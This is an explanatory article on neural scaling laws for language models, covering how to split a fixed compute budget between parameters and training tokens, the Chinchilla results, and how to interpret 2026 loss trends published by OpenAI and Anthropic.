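# Observed scaling trends and fitted scaling laws in choosing between model size and training data

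## The choice between a larger model and more training data

A neural scaling law is an equation that relates a machine-learning model's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit these equations to many small training runs and use them to plan large ones. Tuning a model with many billions of parameters by trial and error is too expensive, as Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) point out in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling.

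Before a large training run, a developer has to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. Both usually help, so a chart showing that models improve with size is not enough to make the choice. The developer needs to know which helps more for the same amount of compute, at a scale that may be far beyond any run so far.

### What a training budget buys

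A language model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size, N, is the number of parameters. Text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. D is the total number of tokens the model processes during training.

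Compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. Researchers call them floating-point operations, or FLOPs. For the standard kind of language model a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The forward pass takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four.

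The formula is less reliable for very long inputs. Li and colleagues note that at context lengths of 128,000 to a million tokens, the computation needed to relate tokens to one another, which grows with input length, may become too large to ignore. Researchers also differ on which parameters to count in N. Tomer Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), count only those in linear layers.

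Once C is fixed, N and D trade against each other directly, since D = C/(6N). A model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. Take a budget of 6 × 10²¹ operations, which any of these four runs would use up:

| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1,000 |
| 5 billion | 200 billion | 40 |
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 10 |
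| 20 billion | 50 billion | 2.5 |

The last column, D divided by N, is the usual way to state a split. Each doubling of the model cuts this ratio to a quarter, because the model has twice as many parameters and trains on half as much text. The billion-parameter model trains on plenty of text but has little capacity to store what the text contains, while the 20-billion-parameter model has the capacity but trains on little text. The compute-optimal split, the one with the lowest predicted loss for the budget, normally lies between such extremes.

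LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens across a passage instead of writing from left to right. Its developers used 1.1 × 10²³ operations to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), it would have been better to use the same number of operations to train a model with 15 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens. That is 80 tokens per parameter, compared with nearly 290 for LLaDA. The recommendation is an extrapolation, because the training runs it is based on used at most 10²¹ operations, about a hundredth of LLaDA's total.

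### Loss and perplexity

To choose between the rows of such a table, a developer needs one number for how good each model would be. Scaling research mostly uses the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a long stretch of text that the model did not see in training.

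If a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.46. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 4.3. One can read it as the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser just as uncertain. Log-perplexity is therefore another name for the loss, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains. The term spread beyond specialists in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own measurements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards.

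The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the number covers only pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. It doesn't measure the effect of later phases, in which developers train the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Scores also depend on the test text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a tokenizer makes longer tokens, the model makes fewer but harder predictions, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. Losses are therefore comparable only when they are measured on the same text with the same tokenizer.

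Loss does not measure success at tasks either. Raschka also makes this distinction, but finds it fascinating how closely loss still follows perceived performance in practice.

### Power laws and the floor

Researchers usually use a power law, f(x) = a·x^(−k), to describe how loss changes with parameters, tokens or compute. In a power law, multiplying x by a given factor shrinks f by the same proportion whatever the starting value of x, and the exponent k sets that proportion. With k = 0.5, quadrupling x halves f, and quadrupling x again halves f again.

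Taking logarithms of both sides of f = a·x^(−k) gives log f = log a − k·log x, a straight line with slope −k. Scaling charts therefore nearly always use logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor. A reader can then find k by measuring the slope of the line.

A power law for loss is a straight line on log-log axes only if the loss can fall to zero, and it probably cannot, because text is partly unpredictable. A more realistic equation adds a constant floor E, so that L = E + a·x^(−k). Suppose that a loss with no floor starts at 2 and halves with each fourfold increase in data, giving 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Adding a floor of 2 changes the sequence to 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25, so the first increase removes a quarter of the loss and the third only a tenth. On log-log axes the curve flattens as it nears the floor, so extending its early part as a straight line would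 overestimate later gains.

Subtracting E from every point makes the line straight again. The result is the reducible loss, which is the left-hand side of the standard power law in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The laws of 2020 described loss with a pure power function, according to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), and later studies added the constant because it improved the fit. Researchers cannot observe E directly, so they have to estimate it from the same runs that give them the exponent.

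### Observed trends and fitted laws

An observed trend is a measured improvement in some metric as scale or time increases, with no tested equation for its causes. For example, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the loss (log-perplexity) of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 against their release dates, using the same sample of OpenAI's own code, kept out of training, to test every model. The paper fits a line in two segments, in which loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

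The chart plots the models' improvement against time, so its line can't distinguish gains from larger models, more or better training text, or better methods. Raschka wished for the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis. That would be more useful to a planner, though it would still combine N and D into a single quantity.

A fitted law is an equation that predicts loss from N and D, with constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. They have to vary model size and data separately to measure the effect of each. Li and colleagues found that 45 of the 51 papers they examined quantified a scaling law. A few others showed only a line of best fit, without specifying how it was obtained.

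A developer planning a training run wants to know how low the loss could go with an unlimited budget, how much the next unit of spending will lower it, and how to divide the budget between parameters and tokens. Not every fitted law provides all three. Li and colleagues distinguish laws that predict loss from laws that give only the best number of parameters, N, for each budget. The second kind is simpler to fit and gives the split directly, but researchers have to fit another equation to predict the best model's loss.

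### From learning curves to training plans

Researchers were forecasting large training runs from small ones before large language models existed. In the early 1990s, a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories was building classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images of handwritten digits into categories, and could not practically train every candidate on its full database. *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) showed that training every candidate on a small sample and keeping the best could select the wrong one, because learning curves can cross. In the paper's illustration, the best classifier at 10,000 examples was the wrong choice if the full database held more than 15,000.

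Cortes and colleagues modelled test error as a + b/l^α, where l is the number of training examples and a is the floor. As l grows, test error falls towards a and training error rises towards it. Subtracting training error from test error cancels the floor and leaves a straight line on log-log axes, whose slope gives the exponent. Adding the two errors gives a nearly constant value of 2a. They applied this method to a new digit-reading network after training it on up to 12,000 images. From three data points, they forecast that training on 60,000 images would give an error less than half that of the older network. This was enough to justify three weeks of training, and the resulting error was close to the forecast.

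That test used a fixed network design, so the fit concerned data alone. A much larger study at the Chinese company Baidu also varied model size. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used roughly 50 years of GPU time (GPUs are the processors on which most AI training runs) on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into portions, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model at each size. In all four fields, error followed a power law in the size of the training set.

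For language models the exponents were very small, between 0.06 and 0.09. At 0.0656, the exponent measured for models predicting whole words, doubling the data lowers the loss by about 4 per cent, and halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much data. Theory had suggested an exponent of 0.5 or 1, and at 0.5 halving the loss would take only four times as much data. Two different network designs had almost the same exponent. In these tests a better design lowered the loss at every data size without changing the exponent.

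Hestness and colleagues also found that adding data eventually stops helping a model of fixed size. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A larger model reaches a lower error, so these plateaus come from limited model size and not from irreducible error. In the word-level experiments, the best model size grew with roughly the 0.7 power of the data, so doubling the data called for a model about 1.6 times as large. This relation between N and D does not show how to split a fixed compute budget between them, because Hestness and colleagues looked for the best model for each amount of data regardless of how much compute it took to train.

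Two years later Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put both quantities into one equation. They trained models of many sizes on many fractions of nine image and text datasets. Along each direction they saw the same pattern: a power-law decline, then a plateau at a level that depended on the other quantity. The simplest equation with that property is a sum,

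error = a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c

where n is the amount of data, m the number of parameters and c the floor. If n grows without limit the first term vanishes, and the error settles at a plateau that only a larger model can lower. The same holds with the roles reversed.

Rosenfeld and colleagues then tested the equation outside the range of the fit. They used models up to a sixteenth of full size, trained on up to an eighth of the data, to predict the errors of larger configurations. The relative errors of the predictions had a mean and a standard deviation below 5 per cent on the image collection ImageNet and the text collection WikiText-103. This was a good result, but at a small scale, as their largest language model had 41 million parameters.

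A fitted scaling law, combined with a formula for training compute such as C ≈ 6ND, can tell a developer how to divide a compute budget between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted such laws to language models and advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on model size. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that parameters and tokens should instead grow in equal proportion. Their result became a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, which later replications broadly supported, according to *Power Lines* (2025). For a budget of 6 × 10²¹ operations, the rule gives a model of about 7 billion parameters trained on about 141 billion tokens.

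## What an observed trend with scale can show

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter came from experiments that varied model size and training data separately. Much of the evidence that larger training runs give better models comes from simpler observations, in which several things change at once. How useful these observations are to a planner depends on which of three quantities they help estimate: the floor, the rate of return on extra compute, and the split between parameters and tokens. The table covers five common ways of observing an improvement.

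| What varies | What a planner can learn | What it confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | None of the three. It gives only the pace at which the loss of released models has fallen. | Compute, N, D, training text, recipe, and each developer's choice of what to release and when |
| Compute, along a scaling ladder with one recipe | The rate of return for that recipe and, if the curve bends enough, an estimate of the floor | N with D, because the two rise together |
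| N, with D fixed | The return on extra parameters at that amount of data | The floor with the loss that comes from limited data |
| D, with N fixed | The return on extra tokens at that model size | The floor with the loss that comes from limited model size |
| N and D, over a grid | All three, though the floor, and any split outside the grid, need a fitted law | Nothing between N and D, but the results hold for one recipe and one kind of training text |

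An invented example makes the differences concrete. Suppose the loss is 2 + 1/√n + 1/√d, where n is model size and d is the amount of data, both in arbitrary units. Compute is then proportional to n × d. Nine runs would give these losses:

| | d = 1 | d = 4 | d = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| n = 4 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| n = 16 | 3.25 | 2.75 | 2.50 |

The real floor for the loss is 2, but a researcher who trains larger and larger models at d = 1 sees the loss fall from 4 to 3.5 to 3.25 and could reasonably conclude that it is levelling off at 3. The extra 1 comes from limited data, and adding parameters will not remove it.

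Raising n and d together gives losses of 4, 3 and 2.5, which approach the correct floor and show how much each 16-fold increase in compute lowers the loss. Those three runs cannot show how to split compute between n and d, because a law with no data term, 2 + 2/√n, fits them equally well. With the whole grid, the researcher can compare the three runs where n × d = 16. They use the same compute and have losses of 3.25, 3.00 and 3.25, so the balanced run is the best. The researcher can make this comparison without an equation, but needs one to choose the split for a budget larger than any in the grid.

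### OpenAI's loss by release date

Developers seldom publish N, D or C for their strongest models, so outsiders mostly have to use release dates instead. The most prominent trend of late 2026, which Cotra and Denain drew from Pachocki's measurements of OpenAI's models, relies on release dates.

OpenAI published figures for 13 base models, which are models at the end of pretraining. Cotra and Denain, who work with the evaluation organisation METR, left an unreleased internal model out of their two-segment fit. Before the bend in February 2026, the loss falls by 0.022 a year, so a fall of 0.088 would take four years. After the bend, it falls by 0.156 a year, and the same fall would take less than seven months.

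The ratio between the two rates, about seven, is uncertain. Two joined lines have four adjustable constants (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend), estimated here from at most 13 points. The earlier slope is also close to zero, so a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. If the later slope is 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 gives a ratio of four and one of 0.016 gives a ratio of ten. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's own range as roughly four to ten, depending on the fit.

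The individual points look less like two lines. thezvi saw little difference between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The loss started to improve with GPT-5.3, and the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was huge. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, was the exception in the flat period because it was a larger model, and its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. GPT-4.5's loss looks unusually low for its release date, but it might fall on the curve if the models were plotted by training compute instead.

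thezvi also mentions a concern that the data may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so its tokens tend to be longer, which raises the loss per token. If it cut code into 3 per cent fewer tokens, a model with a loss of 0.8 would appear to get worse by about 0.025, more than a year's progress at the earlier rate, without any change in its ability. An uncorrected change would make the early years look flatter than they were, and the acceleration larger. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

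### Why scaling laws suggested a slowdown

Cotra and Denain point out that standard scaling laws would have predicted that the loss would fall more slowly over time. Under a power law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same proportion every year, and so by a smaller amount each time. A reducible loss of 0.5 that shrinks by 5 per cent a year falls by 0.025 in the first year, 0.024 in the second and 0.023 in the third.

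If OpenAI produced the steeper line with an unchanged recipe, just by increasing compute faster, it needed more than seven times as many doublings of compute per year, because the loss fell seven times as fast and the curve flattens. If compute had been doubling every year before February 2026, it would have had to grow by a factor of more than 128 (2⁷) a year afterwards, and no developer can add hardware at that pace for long.

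This calculation assumes that compute had been growing steadily, but the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that it had not. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while research ideas and unused computing capacity accumulated. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The trend line bends at almost exactly that date. gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates of the length of the largest training runs are usually three to four months, so there was time to fix the pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research and increase compute in a few steps that may have overlapped.

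gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and faults the METR analysis for leaving it out. It has the advantage of explaining the flat years as well as the steep ones. If compute for pretraining barely grew from 2023 to 2025, even an ordinary increase afterwards would look like a dramatic acceleration. The weakness is that much of the evidence comes from public remarks and outside estimates. OpenAI's chart does not give the compute of any model, so nobody outside the company can check the argument against it.

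### One line, several spending plans

For a developer, the trouble is that quite different causes would produce much the same line and would call for different spending.

If gw is right, the steep fall in loss was largely a one-off. Once the backlog of research and the idle capacity run out, further gains will depend on new hardware and on research at its ordinary pace. A developer should expect the slope to flatten again and should not plan a 2027 model as if the loss will keep falling by 0.156 a year.

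If training recipes keep improving at a faster and faster rate, it makes sense to put more resources into experiments and delay the largest run, because reaching the same loss will take much less compute a few months later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

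Better training text could also explain the trend. Raschka cites working out how much code to include in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. OpenAI's test sample consists of code, so a mix with more code could lower the measured loss without helping as much on other text. A single perplexity figure would not show such a shift. The benchmark in *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by measuring how well models fit 546 separate domains of English text and code. A developer who believed better text explained the trend would spend money on collecting and filtering data, but would first want to see the loss on other domains.

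The choice of trend line affects the forecast. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of capability scores for Anthropic models, some of them unreleased, with several different trend lines. METR had found that progress roughly doubled in speed. dprkay found that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matched the points well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later gave a ratio of 1.69. A jump raises every later forecast by the same amount, while a steeper slope adds more each year, so the gap between the two forecasts grows over time.

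None of these explanations is relevant to the split of compute between parameters and tokens. OpenAI could have put most of the additional compute into either one, and a chart of loss against dates could look the same.

### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This is consistent with gw's account, since a company that had not paused would have no backlog to release. A smaller acceleration across the whole industry would also fit the two curves.

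The levels of the two curves are not comparable. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total negative log probability of 800. The loss per token is 0.8 if the passage is split into 1,000 tokens and 0.67 if it is split into 1,200.

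This matters because Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. He also proposed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would agree not to cross until they can monitor their models better. In the invented example, the two models are equally good, but the second has already passed that range and the first is still some way from it. Davidmanheim adds that several OpenAI employees said an adjustment would not be hard. For instance, one could divide by the number of characters instead of tokens.

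Even then, the two companies' losses would come from different test datasets. The yearly slopes have the same problem as the levels, because extra tokens shrink every change in loss by the same factor. Comparisons within each curve are still valid, such as how much faster the loss fell in 2026 than before.

### GPT-4o and o3

Models can also get much better at tasks with almost no change in pretraining loss. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, in April 2025. The two models finished pretraining with almost equal losses, but GPT-4o has a capability score of 127 and o3 has a score of 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which the developer rewards the model for good answers, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

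The scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. An earlier edition from Epoch AI gave GPT-4o about 128, with an uncertainty interval from 118 to 131, and o3 about 147, with an interval from 144 to 149. The gap is much larger than the uncertainty. GPT-4.5, the larger model that stood out from the flat stretch of OpenAI's curve, scored 137, about 9 points above GPT-4o and 10 below o3, even though o3's loss was no better than GPT-4o's. These gaps show that ranking models by loss can give the wrong order for task performance. They don't measure the separate effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning, because the three models differ in other ways too.

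The two trends also differ in timing. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score grew 90 per cent faster after April 2024, at a time when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. When the loss began to fall steeply in early 2026, neither ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a corresponding break. Techkoll reports that METR, in a research note, suggests this may be because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they produce while working on an answer. Both indices let models use such tokens flexibly, so progress in using them could raise scores while the loss hardly moves. METR describes its notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

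Even the capability trend has more than one possible cause. Epoch AI points out that within a few months, around the time reasoning models appeared, developers were increasing the compute used to answer questions, relying more on reinforcement learning and having models write out their reasoning. An index built from one machine-learning benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

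An industry-wide trend also mixes companies that sped up at different times. In a 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of posts, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the ECI scores by developer. The acceleration of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company had sped up once, so the industry's best score had not sped up twice to four times its original pace. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning explains both cases and came later at Anthropic. METR's findings on Anthropic had led many people to credit AI coding assistants instead.

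The C in C ≈ 6ND covers only pretraining compute, so it leaves out any reinforcement learning done afterward. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability but almost no change in loss, so a developer judging by loss would have seen almost no benefit. He still calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. How well loss predicts scores on a particular task depends on the task.

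### What trends are good for

Despite these problems, a trend needs fewer assumptions than a fitted law. It requires only dated measurements on the same test, without an equation for the causes or an estimate of the floor. It also includes progress that a law for one recipe leaves out by design.

That progress can be large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe (the network design, optimizer and similar settings) and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. Comparing the models by loss would have been unfair because their training text differed, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

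At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, Patel and Han found that better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. A developer with the 2025 text would need about a twelfth of the compute to match the score that the 2019 text gave. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or nearly a doubling every year. A developer relying on a scaling law fitted to the 2019 recipe and text would overestimate the compute now needed for a given score by about that factor. The benchmark scores are noisy, and Patel and Han tried to limit the noise by repeating runs with different random seeds.

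Their budgets were at most about a ten-thousandth of the compute that went into LLaDA, which probably affects the result for recipes. Some improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. Tests at 10¹⁹ would then badly understate the gain at larger scales. A trend over time includes the full gain, but it can't show how much came from the design and how much from the scale that made the design worthwhile.

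The choice of slope may not matter much over short periods. If one forecast has OpenAI's loss falling by 0.022 a year and another by 0.156, they differ by only about 0.03 after three months, but by 0.27 after two years. A further fall of 0.05 would take about four months at the faster rate and more than two years at the slower one. Pachocki's expectation about the range of 0.68 to 0.7 is based on extrapolating recent progress, so its timing depends heavily on whether the loss keeps falling at the faster rate.

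Forecasts are even riskier when they use a trend in one measure to make claims about another. Some forecasters use ECI scores to estimate how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with figures OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

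## How a fitted law gives a floor, a rate of return and a split

To get the floor, the rate of return and the split from one set of runs, a developer needs an equation in which N and D appear separately. The most widely used one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Researchers estimate the five constants E, A, α, B and β from training runs. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed a sum of the same form in 2019, but DeepMind fitted it to language models up to about 400 times as large. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) credit Rosenfeld's paper with the form and the DeepMind study with popularizing it.

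### What the terms mean

E is the floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have.

A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even if training were perfect. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, which are just a sample of the text and allow a limited number of parameter updates. Doubling N multiplies the parameter term by 2^(−α), and doubling D multiplies the data term by 2^(−β).

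The constants A and B are hard to interpret on their own. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated A as 406.4 and α as 0.34. A billion raised to the power 0.34 is about 1,150, so the parameter term adds roughly 0.35 (406.4/1,150) to the loss of a billion-parameter model, a modest amount next to their estimated floor of 1.69.

Because the form adds its terms, it also assumes that an extra billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model trains on a little text or a lot. The earlier law of Kaplan and colleagues lets N and D interact. Hoffmann and colleagues justified the sum with a theoretical argument that separates the error of the best possible model of a given size from the error of incomplete training, and they assumed that the second error does not depend on model size. Theory for much simpler cases suggested exponents of about one half. Both fitted exponents were lower,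 so the loss falls more slowly with N and D than that theory suggested.

### The DeepMind experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens. By comparison, most of the papers in Li and colleagues' survey that reported how many data points they used to fit each law used fewer than 50.

They also matched the learning rate schedule to the length of each run. The learning rate sets how much the training program adjusts the model at each step, and developers usually lower it towards the end. If the schedule is much longer than the run, training stops while the adjustments are still large, which makes the loss worse. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25 per cent longer than the run. If the schedules had not been matched, short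 runs would have looked bad for a reason unrelated to the amount of data.

They then estimated the split in three ways.

**Envelopes of training curves.** *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports runs of four different lengths for each model size, spanning a factor of 16, and tracks how the loss fell as each run used more compute. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the run with the lowest loss gives the best model size N and number of training tokens D. These points form an envelope beneath the training curves, and a power law fitted to them shows how the best N and D grow with compute. All of the points came from the last 15 per cent of their runs.

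Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each one, giving smaller models more tokens to keep compute equal. At each budget, the final loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, because models at one end are too small and models at the other are trained on too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget, and then fitted a power law relating the nine best sizes to compute.

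They fitted the five constants directly to the final losses from both sets of runs, using a measure of error that gives outliers less weight.

Only the direct fit also predicts the loss of the best model. All three methods suggested that N and D should grow at similar rates:

| Method | Best N grows as | Best D grows as | Tokens for a 67-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 1.5 trillion |
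| Parabolas | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 1.7 trillion |
| Direct fit | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 4.1 trillion |

The exponents differ only slightly, but the values in the last column differ a lot. For the 67-billion-parameter model, the envelopes give about 22 tokens per parameter and the parabolas about 25, but the direct fit gives about 61. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) traced the direct fit's odd result to a fitting program that stopped before finding the best constants.

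The agreement between the envelopes and the parabolas gives some confidence in the methods, but all the runs used one recipe and one mixture of text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the parabola method on two other datasets. On C4, a collection of web text, N and D again both grew as C^0.50. On computer code from GitHub, N grew as C^0.53 and D as C^0.47.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. The three methods put the best size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end of that range and trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same compute.

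Chinchilla, the smaller model, was clearly better than Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla scored higher in 51 subjects and lower in four. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4 per cent. It also had a lower loss on all 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection of text. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, so it also takes less computation to run, a practical advantage that these results don't include.

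Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than the split between model size and training data. It used a newer optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into adjustments), kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training, and had a slightly different tokenizer and text mixture. In a side experiment with a 680-million-parameter model, the Chinchilla setup clearly beat the Gopher setup at equal size, so some of the gain at 70 billion parameters must have come from the setup. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that a model trained on more than four times as much text is more likely to have seen parts of the test text, so they put more weight on benchmarks where this is less of a concern.

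"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" has only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla. They are strong evidence that Gopher was far too large for its budget, but they don't show that Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters was the best choice, because nobody trained a 40-billion-parameter model for comparison. The best model size also grew a little more slowly at high compute than a power law predicts, which would favour even smaller models.

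### Deriving the split

The fitted law turns the choice between N and D into a short calculation. With C fixed, the product ND is also fixed. Call it K, so that K = C/6 and D = K/N. Putting this into the law leaves a single unknown:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·K^(−β)·N^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·K^(−β)·N^(β−1) = 0

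Multiplying by N, and using K/N = D, gives the condition for the best split:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Suppose a developer makes the model 1 per cent larger and uses 1 per cent fewer tokens, which leaves compute unchanged. The parameter term falls by about α per cent and the data term rises by about β per cent. The model should be larger if the fall is bigger in absolute terms than the rise, and smaller if the rise is bigger. At the best split, the two changes cancel.

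Solving the condition together with ND = C/6 gives the best N and D for any budget:

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (βB/αA)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

These two formulas also give the rate of return. If N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), then A/N^α shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data term shrinks at exactly the same rate, so the whole reducible loss does too:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reaches the same result by the same substitution. The exponent on compute is always smaller than both α and β, because the developer must split each increase in compute between model size and training data. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) calls this exponent a parallel sum, meaning that its reciprocal is 1/α + 1/β, as with resistors in parallel. When α and β are equal, the exponent on compute is half of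 either.

### One budget in numbers

Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants from 240 of the DeepMind runs, whose values they read off a published chart:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With a budget of 6 × 10²¹ operations, so that ND = 10²¹, the formulas give a best split of 7.0 billion parameters and 144 billion tokens, or about 21 tokens per parameter. The table compares it with the four splits of this budget considered at the start.

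| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1,000 | 0.357 | 0.085 | 2.259 |
| 5 billion | 200 billion | 40 | 0.204 | 0.153 | 2.174 |
| 7.0 billion | 144 billion | 21 | 0.182 | 0.173 | 2.172 |
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 10 | 0.160 | 0.197 | 2.175 |
| 20 billion | 50 billion | 2.5 | 0.126 | 0.254 | 2.198 |

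At the best split, the floor makes up more than four fifths of the loss, leaving 0.355 that can be reduced by increasing N and D.

The valley is very flat near the bottom. The models with 5 and 10 billion parameters have losses within 0.003 of the best, although one has four times as many tokens per parameter as the other. Missing the best split by a little therefore raises the loss very little, but it also makes the best split hard to locate, because a small error in the measured losses can move the estimated bottom of the valley a long way.

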